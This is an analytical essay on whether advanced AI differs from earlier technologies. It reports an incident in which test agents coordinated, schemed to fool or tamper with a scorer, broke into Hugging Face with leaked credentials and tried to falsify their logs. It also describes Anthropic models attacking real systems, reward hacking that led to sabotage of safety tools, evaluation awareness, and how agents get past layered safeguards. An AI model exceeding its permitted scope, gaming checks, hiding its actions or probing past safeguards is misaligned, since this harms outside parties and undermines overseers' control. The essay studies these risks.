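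Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and began leaving one another messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

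The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Agents found login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, used them to get further into the company's systems, and shared what they learned. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI reports that they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, with limited success. A large share of the runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

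Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of the 100. Most early accounts, including Alexander's, had instead assumed that the agents were after the answers.

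The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read parts of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. They couldn't question the main model, their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. They didn't have time to check the figures on motive closely, so only large differences, such as 97 versus 21, deserve much weight.

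### Agents that risked their own tasks

It is harder to explain why the agents helped each other than why they hacked the scoring system. Agents volunteered for experiments on the system even though some of these could ruin their own runs. One tried to force its own environment to restart so that the others could learn from the result. It never reported back, and the others concluded that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the experiment. Coordinating agents sent recruiters to find agents with little time left, and the recruiters sometimes pressed hard. One agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, but apparently went ahead after another reminded it of the promise and said the result would save hundreds.

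Many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they expected the scorer to fail them for having already seen their flag. Several gave this as a reason for agreeing. Some agents, though, attached risky experiments to work they still expected to pass, and noted in their reasoning that only the others would benefit. But the agent that had first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

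The agents understood the rules. Wijk and colleagues found that they often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had suggested the plan complied. Such objections rarely made much difference. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

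### The four properties

| Property | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Full | Nobody approved individual actions during several days of work |
| Goal-directedness | Full | When the intended weakness led nowhere, agents tried one new route after another |
| Replication | Blank | OpenAI launched the agents, which recruited one another instead of making copies, and the test didn't cover copying |
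| Strategic adaptation | Full against automated checks | Agents prepared for a check before it arrived, though there was none, and got around security checks that blocked them |

Only the last score separates this case from earlier technologies. Unlike bacteria or copies of Conficker, the agents behaved as if they anticipated checks, like the smuggler who hears about next month's searches. They seem to have anticipated almost exclusively automated checks, since the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. It is unknown how they would have behaved if they had expected a human investigation.

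The scores could differ between a single agent and the group. The agent that started the message board had limited computing time, so it passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and more time left. That agent then directed hundreds of others, and the group's project outlasted the runs of the agents that began it. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and two days later new agents built another. The agent that built the main board doesn't appear to have known about any earlier one, so it may not have been resisting a correction.

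### New goals, too much persistence, or human failure

Cotra takes the most alarming view of the incident. In a personal essay published the same week as the investigation, she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases involved single agents altering tests or opening answer files, while in this one more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual runs. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and that they would probably be capable of this within six months. They might then get newer models to join them and weaken the monitoring, while the company handed over more of its work to them.

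Her figure measures how far the agents had moved along a scale that combines numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceit. It is not a probability, and nobody knows how long the scale is. The incident is impressive evidence of cooperation but much weaker evidence of lasting ambition, because most of what the agents did makes sense as a way to get a passing score. The agent that directed much of the work lost interest in Hugging Face once others reported no connection to its own test.

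Alexander's explanation is that the agents pursued success at the task too hard. He argues that when companies train models on tasks such as coding and hacking, the models acquire goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat whatever worked before, and to gain abilities that make success more likely in general. OpenAI found support for this in its training records. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it, and the training process rewarded the copying. Cheating and probing for forbidden access both became more common as training went on.

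The same explanation may cover the volunteers. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and some had learned during training to improvise their own channels, which their rewards then reinforced. Helping other agents might therefore be a habit, like GPT-5.1's use of the calculator, rather than a loyalty that the agents would defend. But helping is no longer a means to the agent's own score, so "task success" doesn't describe it well. If Cotra is right that new goals are forming, this behavior is the most likely to reflect one.

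Alexander doesn't find his explanation comforting. In the best-known thought experiment about dangerous AI, a system told to make paperclips converts the whole world into them, and it too is only trying to succeed at its task. In a powerful enough system, pursuing task success could be as dangerous as pursuing new goals, but the two problems would need different fixes. Better tasks and rewards should help a great deal if the agents were only trying to pass. If they have developed other goals, they may behave well in training and still keep those goals.

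A third explanation is that people were to blame. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, a shared store of software and a shared password for it. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents using the store as a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the store. They made some repairs and resumed testing two days later. The impossible tasks clearly mattered. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so they were about 47 times as likely to come up there as the other tasks.

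These failures explain how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, and why so many of them were looking for a way out of their task. They don't fully explain why the agents took it. The agents had instructions to use only the intended weakness, and they knew they were breaking them. Even when such failures make an attack possible, it still matters which agents would carry one out.

### What Anthropic found when it changed the evidence

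The same disagreement arose over Anthropic's models, and the company tried to settle it by experiment. In seven test runs, Claude models attacked real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left them connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the attacks to human error, saying that no model decided to break out and that the environment had accidentally misled them. Anthropic said much the same in July.

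In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its researchers had edited the evidence in the transcripts and rerun the models from various points. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

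An honest mistake should disappear when the evidence improves, so the Mythos 5 result counts against a purely human explanation. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, of coordination between agents or of attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has also given METR access for an independent investigation.

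In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error, for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Milder behaviour of the same kind turned up outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, described four kinds of unintended action on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool, and submitted sensitive forms that it should have left alone. In one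 such form, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description.

Anthropic says that these actions had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier incidents. They still matter for premise 2, because they suggest that a model can get around obstacles even outside a hacking test and with its safeguards on. Nothing in them suggests an aim beyond finishing the job, and a model with its own goals would have little reason to send the police a false tip.

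Some results give more reason to think that AI systems can pursue goals of their own. International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an experimental Anthropic model trained on real coding tasks. The model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. The researchers linked the change to reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic also describes models that act on a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. These cases suggest that learning to cheat can lead a model to develop wider aims, as Cotra fears, but they don't show that this happened with the Hugging Face agents.

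Developers can apparently reduce the behaviour. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A drop that large fits a trained habit better than a persistent goal. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may be a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet. Awareness of being tested also makes results for later models hard to interpret. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that such awareness influenced a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, and that Anthropic gives almost no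 estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour.

Premise 2 is therefore already true of some systems in its weakest sense. Nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to deceive a scorer or break into another company. The agents acted on those aims for several days, so the unstated premise that a system will get the chance to act on unintended goals also held. There is some evidence of goals that outlast a task, mainly in the help that agents gave one another. There is hardly any evidence that a system in ordinary use values an unintended goal for its own sake, and Harari's "will to survive" would have to be such a goal.

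### What would decide between the explanations

The three explanations overlap, since careless people can give an overly persistent agent its opportunity. But they imply different behavior by agents in situations that researchers could set up.

| Situation | If agents have new goals | If they want task success | If people caused the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent learns that it has already passed | It goes on working for the group | It stops | It stops |
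| Helping others would cost it a task that it can pass | It often helps anyway | It refuses | It refuses, unless it takes the requests for instructions |
| It has clear limits and an easy way to report a broken task | It looks for ways around the limits | It respects them only if breaking them would lower its score | It respects them and reports the task |

Preliminary experiments already provide some evidence on the last row. After the incident, OpenAI reran hacking tasks with the instructions and software it supplies to customers, and the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. This supports the human explanation more than the other two, though an agent that behaves well because it expects to lose marks could produce the same result. Rerunning the tasks with an easy way to report a broken task, but no penalty for ignoring the limits, would help to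 distinguish these two possibilities.

The most revealing experiment may be to tell the agents the truth about the scorer. They already had the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they expected a check that didn't exist. Agents whose only goal was to pass would hand in their flags and stop. If some kept the message board going and continued gathering passwords, they would be pursuing something beyond the score. Alexander suggests a harsher test: whether an agent resists being switched off when that would prevent a good result. An agent that resisted before the test ended might be trying to finish the task or pursuing a new goal, so researchers would also have to try switching it off after it had passed.

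Training records could help to explain why some agents volunteered to sacrifice their own runs. If agents do this only after training that rewarded cooperation, and stop when retrained without that reward, the habit explanation is probably right. Sacrifices that continued after such retraining would be much better evidence of a goal. OpenAI has the records, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the model that did most of the damage, because the company stopped running it on 25 July and moved its weights into restricted storage.

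## Whether advanced AI has to be built as an agent

OpenAI trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be very persistent, connected it to software it could act on, and let it work without anyone approving its steps. The company could have made each of those decisions differently. Perhaps AI breaks with earlier technologies only because companies choose to build agents, and a system that just answered questions would remain a tool no matter how capable it became.

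### Tools that only advise

Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that warned about dangerous AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would score best on some measure, but a tool shows the user the result, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can ask for another, and the software has no reason to trick the driver into accepting the first.

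The proposal is appealing because a person can review a plan before anything happens. *Tools versus agents*, one of the replies, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease. Anyone who read both would know which to reject. But most plans are longer, and their drawbacks are harder to spot. A summary might leave out the most important one. People also check less carefully once they trust a system, and the army had trained its Patriot crews to trust theirs.

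Tools also tend to turn into agents. In a comment on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described how this happens in his own work. He writes a program that answers some question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He needed long experience and many errors to learn to do this without making a mess, and he still got surprises.

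Karnofsky became less confident in the tool approach, though he still thought it had some potential. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he writes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, may make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also guessed that developers would generally be able to see how a system reached its answers, but this is very hard with modern neural networks.

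### What a system gains by acting

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues that tools will lose to agents in both speed and intelligence. To illustrate the argument about speed, suppose a programming job takes ten hours, nine to write the code and one for a colleague to review it. Skipping the review would save 10% of the time. If AI cuts the writing to nine minutes, the whole job takes 69 minutes, and skipping the review would make it more than seven times as fast. The better the AI gets, the more speed a firm gives up by keeping a person in the process.

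The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more from each observation if it can choose what to observe. Suppose a material stops conducting electricity somewhere on a scale of 1,023 temperatures. A system that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs ten tests. A system that receives the results in random order has to wait for the two temperatures on either side of the change, which takes about 680 tests on average. Gwern finds similar gains throughout machine learning, for example in systems that choose which examples to train on or how long to spend on a question.

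However, a system can choose a test without running it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a system that only makes predictions can still recommend good experiments. A laboratory that followed ten such recommendations would find the temperature as surely as an agent, but more slowly. The delay would matter much more if the system needed a million tests.

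Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can match any tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except talk. An agent could limit itself in this way, but the proof doesn't show that a particular agent would.

### Bounded services and Scientist AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption that very capable AI would be a single rational mind pursuing a goal. He expected a large collection of services instead, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones. Together, the services could do whatever people wanted from a superintelligence, though none would need aims beyond its own task.

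Much AI use does look like this. But limiting a system's task doesn't necessarily limit the means it uses. Each agent in the Hugging Face incident had only one exercise to complete, yet hundreds of them attacked another company. The safety of Drexler's arrangement therefore depends on how strong the barriers between the services are.

Bengio and colleagues want to remove agency altogether. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, their term for the range of things a system can do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be extremely intelligent but has no affordances. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent, with as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers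 to questions. People could use it for research, including on how to build safer AI, or to check the actions of agents.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues agree in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that capability and agency are separable in theory. But they point out that even a system that only answers questions acts on the world through its text. If its goal is to predict accurately, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to steer its users towards easier questions. For example, suppose a bank has a 90% chance of surviving if nobody predicts trouble, but a public forecast of failure would start a run with a 99% chance of ruining it. A system rewarded for being right would do better by forecasting failure.

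To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would keep the system's training objective independent of its effects on the world. They would also ask it what would happen if it didn't exist or if its answer had no influence. In the bank example, it would give a 10% chance of failure, and it would gain nothing by causing a run. But that figure assumes the forecast has no influence, so a regulator who wanted to publish it would still have to work out what effect publishing it might have.

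Proponents of Scientist AI expect it to become safer as it gets more computing power, because its training objective has only one best solution, the correct set of probabilities. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and nobody can say in advance how far a real system would fall short.

If companies build agents anyway, a Scientist AI could estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and block any action above some limit. It would also need a limit on the total risk from an agent's actions, because small risks add up. Suppose it allowed any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. An agent taking 1,000 actions a day just below that limit would have almost a 10% chance of causing serious harm every day, if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

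Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated a complete Scientist AI yet, and Genewein and colleagues still discuss it as a proposal. Even a finished one would be easy to misuse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, reporting the result, and asking again. Software could run that loop without a person, much as it does for the language models inside today's agents.

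### What buyers want

Advanced AI doesn't have to be built as an agent, but there are strong economic reasons to build it that way. Chai and Railton observe that a passenger who had to specify every manoeuvre of a driverless taxi might as well drive. The car also has to avoid accidents faster than it could consult anyone. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) compares the user of an advanced AI to a lawyer who takes his car to a mechanic and says it is making an odd noise. It would cost the lawyer far more to investigate the noise and explain exactly how to fix it than to leave that to the mechanic.

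The work saved by giving an AI a goal instead of instructions grows quickly with the length of the job. A job with 20 points at which one of two things could happen can go in more than a million ways (2²⁰), and nobody will write instructions for them all. One goal and a few constraints can cover every case, including those the user didn't foresee, but the constraints then also have to rule out harmful methods the user never considered. Thompson concludes that advanced AI will seek goals by design, and that the problem-solving ability that makes it useful can also lead it to dangerous instrumental goals.

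In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They expect a constant temptation to let AI do larger jobs from start to finish. They also think that requiring a person to approve every action usually either turns approval into a formality or makes the firm lose to a less careful rival. But they predict that market forces will keep people in control by other means, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving AI only the permissions it needs, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using.

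Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the driverless car business. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these differences, which seems likely. But a car crash is hard to hide, and a regulator could take away Cruise's licence. They also point out that meatpackers and steamboat companies competed by cutting safety while other people bore the harm, until regulation changed that. The essay leaves out military AI, where the pressure to act faster than an opponent may be greatest.

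### Delegating to unreliable agents

Whether error-prone agents make business sense depends on how often they fail and how much their failures cost. The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges rate AI agents' work on real freelance projects at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Agents have become much more capable since then.

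An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a professional charges $1,000 for a project, while an agent's attempt and a review of it cost $150 together. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 90% of failures, and the client then pays the professional to do the job properly. If the agent succeeds with probability p and each missed failure costs the client D dollars, the expected cost is

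$$150+(1-p)\,(0.9\times 1000+0.1\,D).$$

At a success rate of 2.5%, this comes to more than $1,000 even if missed failures cost nothing, so the client should hire the professional. If the agent succeeded 40% of the time, the cost would be $690 plus 6% of D, so the agent would be cheaper as long as a missed failure cost less than about $5,200. A missed failure may cost less than that in a logo or a spreadsheet, but not in the software in a pacemaker. A firm can also raise the success rate by giving its agents only the kinds of task they do well.

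Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore seems right where a mistake would seriously harm the firm that delegates the work. It fails where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and better agents will make those cases more common. It also fails where someone else bears the losses. D includes only the client's losses, so it would have left out the damage to Hugging Face.

The calculation supports Gwern's view of the demand for agents, since a firm can gain by delegating even when more than half of the attempts fail. But it gives the firm no reason to give up control of the goals, because a person in the example still sets the task and can reject the result.

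### Autonomy without goals of its own

A taxi passenger wants the car to choose the route, but hardly anyone would pay for a car that chose the destination. Buyers have an economic reason to want AI systems that are autonomous and goal-directed, but not systems with goals of their own, meaning goals that nobody intended.

There may be exceptions. Bengio and colleagues expect that some people will deliberately give AI a drive to preserve itself, because they want more humanlike company or would be happy to see AI replace humanity. The developer would have intended that goal, but everyone else would face the same danger. Chai and Railton note that animals and people revise even their end goals, which helps them adapt. A research agent told to improve a battery might likewise be more useful if it could drop that goal when it found that the charger was at fault. But it could instead report the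 fault and let a person change the task.

Unintended goals are more likely to arise as a by-product of training. Rewarding an AI for success at hard tasks makes it persistent, which buyers want, but sometimes also makes it willing to break rules, which they don't want. Buyers notice the persistence at once but may not discover the rule-breaking until it does damage, so the market gives developers a weaker incentive to remove it.

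A tool can also do more than give advice, which is all Karnofsky's tools did. A driverless taxi acts without approval, but it is still a tool if it goes where the passenger asked by means the company allows.

Advanced AI that only gives advice would remain a tool as long as people had the time and knowledge to reject the advice, training didn't reward the system for influencing them, and nobody connected it to software that carried the advice out. Developers control the training, and employers decide how much time reviewers get. The last condition is harder to keep. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to connect it to such software, but once the company has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can connect it.

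For autonomous AI to remain a tool, developers would have to train it to respect limits its users may not think to state. Whoever deployed it would have to set permissions it couldn't change, in case the training failed. Both safeguards cost money, and much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for them. So although whether AI breaks with earlier technologies depends partly on how people choose to build it, one careful company can't make that choice for everyone. Governments would have to hold its competitors to the same standard.

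Competition between countries creates the same problem, and Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can solve it. They hope a useful non-agentic system would make agreement easier, because governments would have less to give up. Substitutes for CFCs made it easier for countries to phase them out in a similar way. But an agent running on a private server may leave no trace that outsiders can measure, whereas scientists could detect illegal CFC production by measuring the air.

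## Which lessons depend on the technology being a tool

Many lessons from past technologies depend on the technology behaving the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, as CFCs do when they drift through the air. Other lessons depend only on how firms, courts or hospitals work. Premise 3 of Harari's argument, that the lessons of past technologies apply only to instruments, does not distinguish between the two kinds. To test the premise, the table below lists eight common lessons, with the condition that made each one true and whichever of the four properties would make it fail.

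| Lesson | What made it true | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is slow | Firms, workers and regulators had to change before a technology could do much | Nothing, while AI reaches people through firms; replication, if it spreads without buyers |
| Accidents teach | People noticed the failure, survived it and fixed the cause | Strategic adaptation, if the system hides failures or gets round the fix |
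| Tested systems deserve more trust | Systems behaved in tests as they did in use | Strategic adaptation |
| Layered safeguards multiply protection | The layers failed for unrelated reasons | Goal-directedness, if the system looks for a way past all of them |
| Liability disciplines users | Courts could find someone responsible who had something to lose | None of the four, though autonomy makes it harder to connect harm with a decision |
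| Governments can control scarce inputs | The technology needed something that few could make and nobody could copy | Replication |
| Emergency stops work | People noticed in time, knew where the system was running, and could reach a stop it didn't affect | Autonomy at high speed, replication or strategic adaptation |
| Resilience limits harm | Enough survived for people to rebuild | Nothing, for most harms; strategic adaptation, if the system attacks the means of recovery |

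Premise 3 is therefore false as a general statement. Slow adoption, liability and resilience mostly survive even if an AI system has goals.

None of the entries in the last column requires the system to have its own goal, either. If an AI agent is trying to empty a bank's accounts, the bank faces the same problem whether or not a thief chose that goal. But if a company's own agent has a goal the company didn't intend, the agent may adapt to the company's tests and attempts to stop it.

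### Firms, courts and materials

The lesson that adoption is slow depends least on the technology being a tool. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their review of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used statistical methods that were decades old, largely because the mistakes of more complicated models are hard to anticipate. A court would have the same reason for caution if the model had goals. But this caution comes from people who would suffer for a mistake. Someone who releases an AI-driven worm has no such reason to wait, and the worm takes over machines whose owners never chose to adopt it.

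Liability doesn't depend on the technology being a tool. English law makes a tiger's keeper pay for almost any harm the tiger does, however careful the keeper was, even though the tiger has goals of its own. But a court must be able to connect the harm with somebody who can pay. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this is fairly easy after a car crash and extremely hard with social media, where researchers still disagree about what harm the algorithms have done. Winter (2026) warns in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A rule like the one for tigers would help, because the court would have to establish only whose system it was, not why it acted. Even so, a firm worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so liability for a possible $20 billion disaster deters it no more than liability for a $1 billion one.

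Controls on scarce inputs fail because models can be copied, which has little to do with whether they have goals. A nuclear weapon needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Few countries can make either, and a country that gives some away has that much less. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them and keep the original. The chips that train the largest models are still scarce, so governments may be able to limit who trains one. They have much less chance of limiting who runs a small model, since the model inside the Toronto worm fitted on a single graphics processor.

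Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such controls anyway. They think confining powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and weaken everyone else's defences, and they would rather make society more resilient, partly by encouraging openly available models. They admit that this could lead to the release of an uncontrollable system if their view of AI is wrong. So two of the lessons in the table conflict, and a government can't fully follow both.

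### Nature and opponents

Most of the other lessons come from engineers' experience with things that fail by chance. Norbert Wiener used two devils from theology in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) to explain why that experience doesn't carry over to opponents. The Manichaean devil wants to win and will use any trick to do so. The Augustinian devil is only disorder and human ignorance. It may be very hard to understand, but once people understand it, it doesn't change its behaviour to confuse them again.

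Wiener compared scientists with chess players. Scientists face what he called the Augustinian devil, because nature doesn't scheme. A physicist can fail at an experiment a hundred times and needs to succeed only once, since nature learns nothing from the failures. A chess player can lose the game with one bad move, because an opponent is waiting to exploit it.

Accidents are most instructive when their cause cannot adapt to the remedy. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight. Investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they designed and tested cabins. Fatigue has caused other accidents since, but it does not adapt to new designs. People who intend harm, such as hijackers, can adapt. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines strengthened cockpit doors so that nobody could force them open from outside. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such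 a door to lock out his captain, then flew the aircraft into a mountain with 150 people on board.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, worked out how this difference affects estimates of risk. America's Department of Homeland Security was using a method from the study of nuclear reactor accidents. It multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that the attack would succeed and by the harm a successful attack would do. Defenders of the method argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, for terrorists as much as for earthquakes. Brown and Cox answered that an attack depends on what the attacker knows, which can include the analysis itself.

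Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the list might avoid the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He chooses the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because he saw it. This can't happen with earthquakes, which aren't affected by how experts rank them.

Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, as another of their examples shows. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. If nobody has prepared, a successful attack kills a million people. Preparing heavily for one plan would cut the deaths from it to 100,000, and preparing lightly for both would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. The standard method predicts that the attacker will choose B. Preparing heavily for B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6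 × 900,000), while preparing lightly for both saves only 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000).

But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and he then turns to A, for which nobody has prepared. Preparing heavily for B still saves 540,000 lives. Preparing lightly for both now saves

$$0.6\times 800{,}000+0.4\times 0.3\times 800{,}000=576{,}000.$$

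The defender's figures for both plans were right, and the advice was still wrong.

The numbers are invented. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can try to model what an attacker might learn, but in a reply to their critics they warn that asking analysts to guess what terrorists know may be worse than useless when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. They also claim that experts predict opponents' actions slightly less accurately than random guessing, which probably goes too far. Philip Tetlock, whose research they cite for this claim, later found teams of amateurs who forecast political events quite well.

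In 2011 Brown and Cox could group engineered systems with earthquakes, as things that do no research before they act. An AI agent is an engineered system that can do research, as OpenAI's agents did when they read the paper about their own test. But much of what people use AI for still involves no such research. A translation program that gets one contract in a thousand wrong doesn't choose which one, so its past error rate is a sound guide to its future error rate as long as it gets similar contracts.

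### Three safeguards and one shared flaw

Suppose a company has three safeguards around an AI agent: a limit on its permissions, a program that monitors it and a person who reviews its work. Each fails 1% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three fail together with probability

$$0.01\times 0.01\times 0.01=0.000001,$$

or once in a million. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the safeguards share a flaw, such as one password that opens all three, and that the agent would find it. The probability that the agent gets past everything is

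$$0.05+0.95\times 0.000001\approx 0.05.$$

The risk is about 5%, which is 50,000 times the original estimate. A fourth safeguard with the same flaw would reduce the second term from roughly one in a million to one in a hundred million but leave the total at about 5%. Halving the chance of a shared flaw would halve the risk.

The searching matters as much as the flaw. If the agent did not look for the password, it might come across it during ordinary work once in 10,000 times. The total risk would then be about six in a million (0.05 × 0.0001 + 0.95 × 0.000001). A set of safeguards can therefore have an excellent record for years and then fail against a system that looks for a way through. The system only has to be goal-directed, since it can try one route after another without any idea that somebody is opposing it.

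Even when safeguards fail independently, a system that searches for a way past them can get through more easily if it can work on them one at a time. A lock with three dials of 100 positions has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right position, a thief needs at most 300 tries. Similarly, an agent that keeps whatever progress it makes would need an average of 300 attempts to get past three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, compared with a million if it had to beat all three at once. The remedy is to notice failed attempts and cut the agent off, which requires someone to monitor it.

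Shared flaws are common in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four incidents, all in tests that the same outside partner had built with the same mistaken connection to the internet. More broadly, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that many institutions may come to depend on the same few models, which would expose them to the same flaws. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent it watches is an extreme case.

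### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Testing raises a similar difficulty. Suppose an AI system completes 3,000 trials without a failure. Statisticians can set an upper limit on its true failure rate p by asking how high the rate could be before a clean run became very unlikely. At 95% confidence, "very unlikely" means a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%.$$

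The system probably fails less than once in a thousand uses. That may not be good enough, since a million uses could still produce up to a thousand failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. It also assumes that the system behaves the same in trials as in use, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance. A steel beam meets this assumption automatically, but Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted more on the road than in official emissions tests, so no number of those tests would have revealed their road emissions.

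Recent evidence makes that assumption hard to take for granted. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, gives the same figure.

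If a system behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and it suspected one in 96% of trials, only the other 4%, or 120 of the 3,000, would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The same formula would then give a limit of about 2.5% instead of 0.1%. If the system recognised every trial as a test, the formula could not give a limit.

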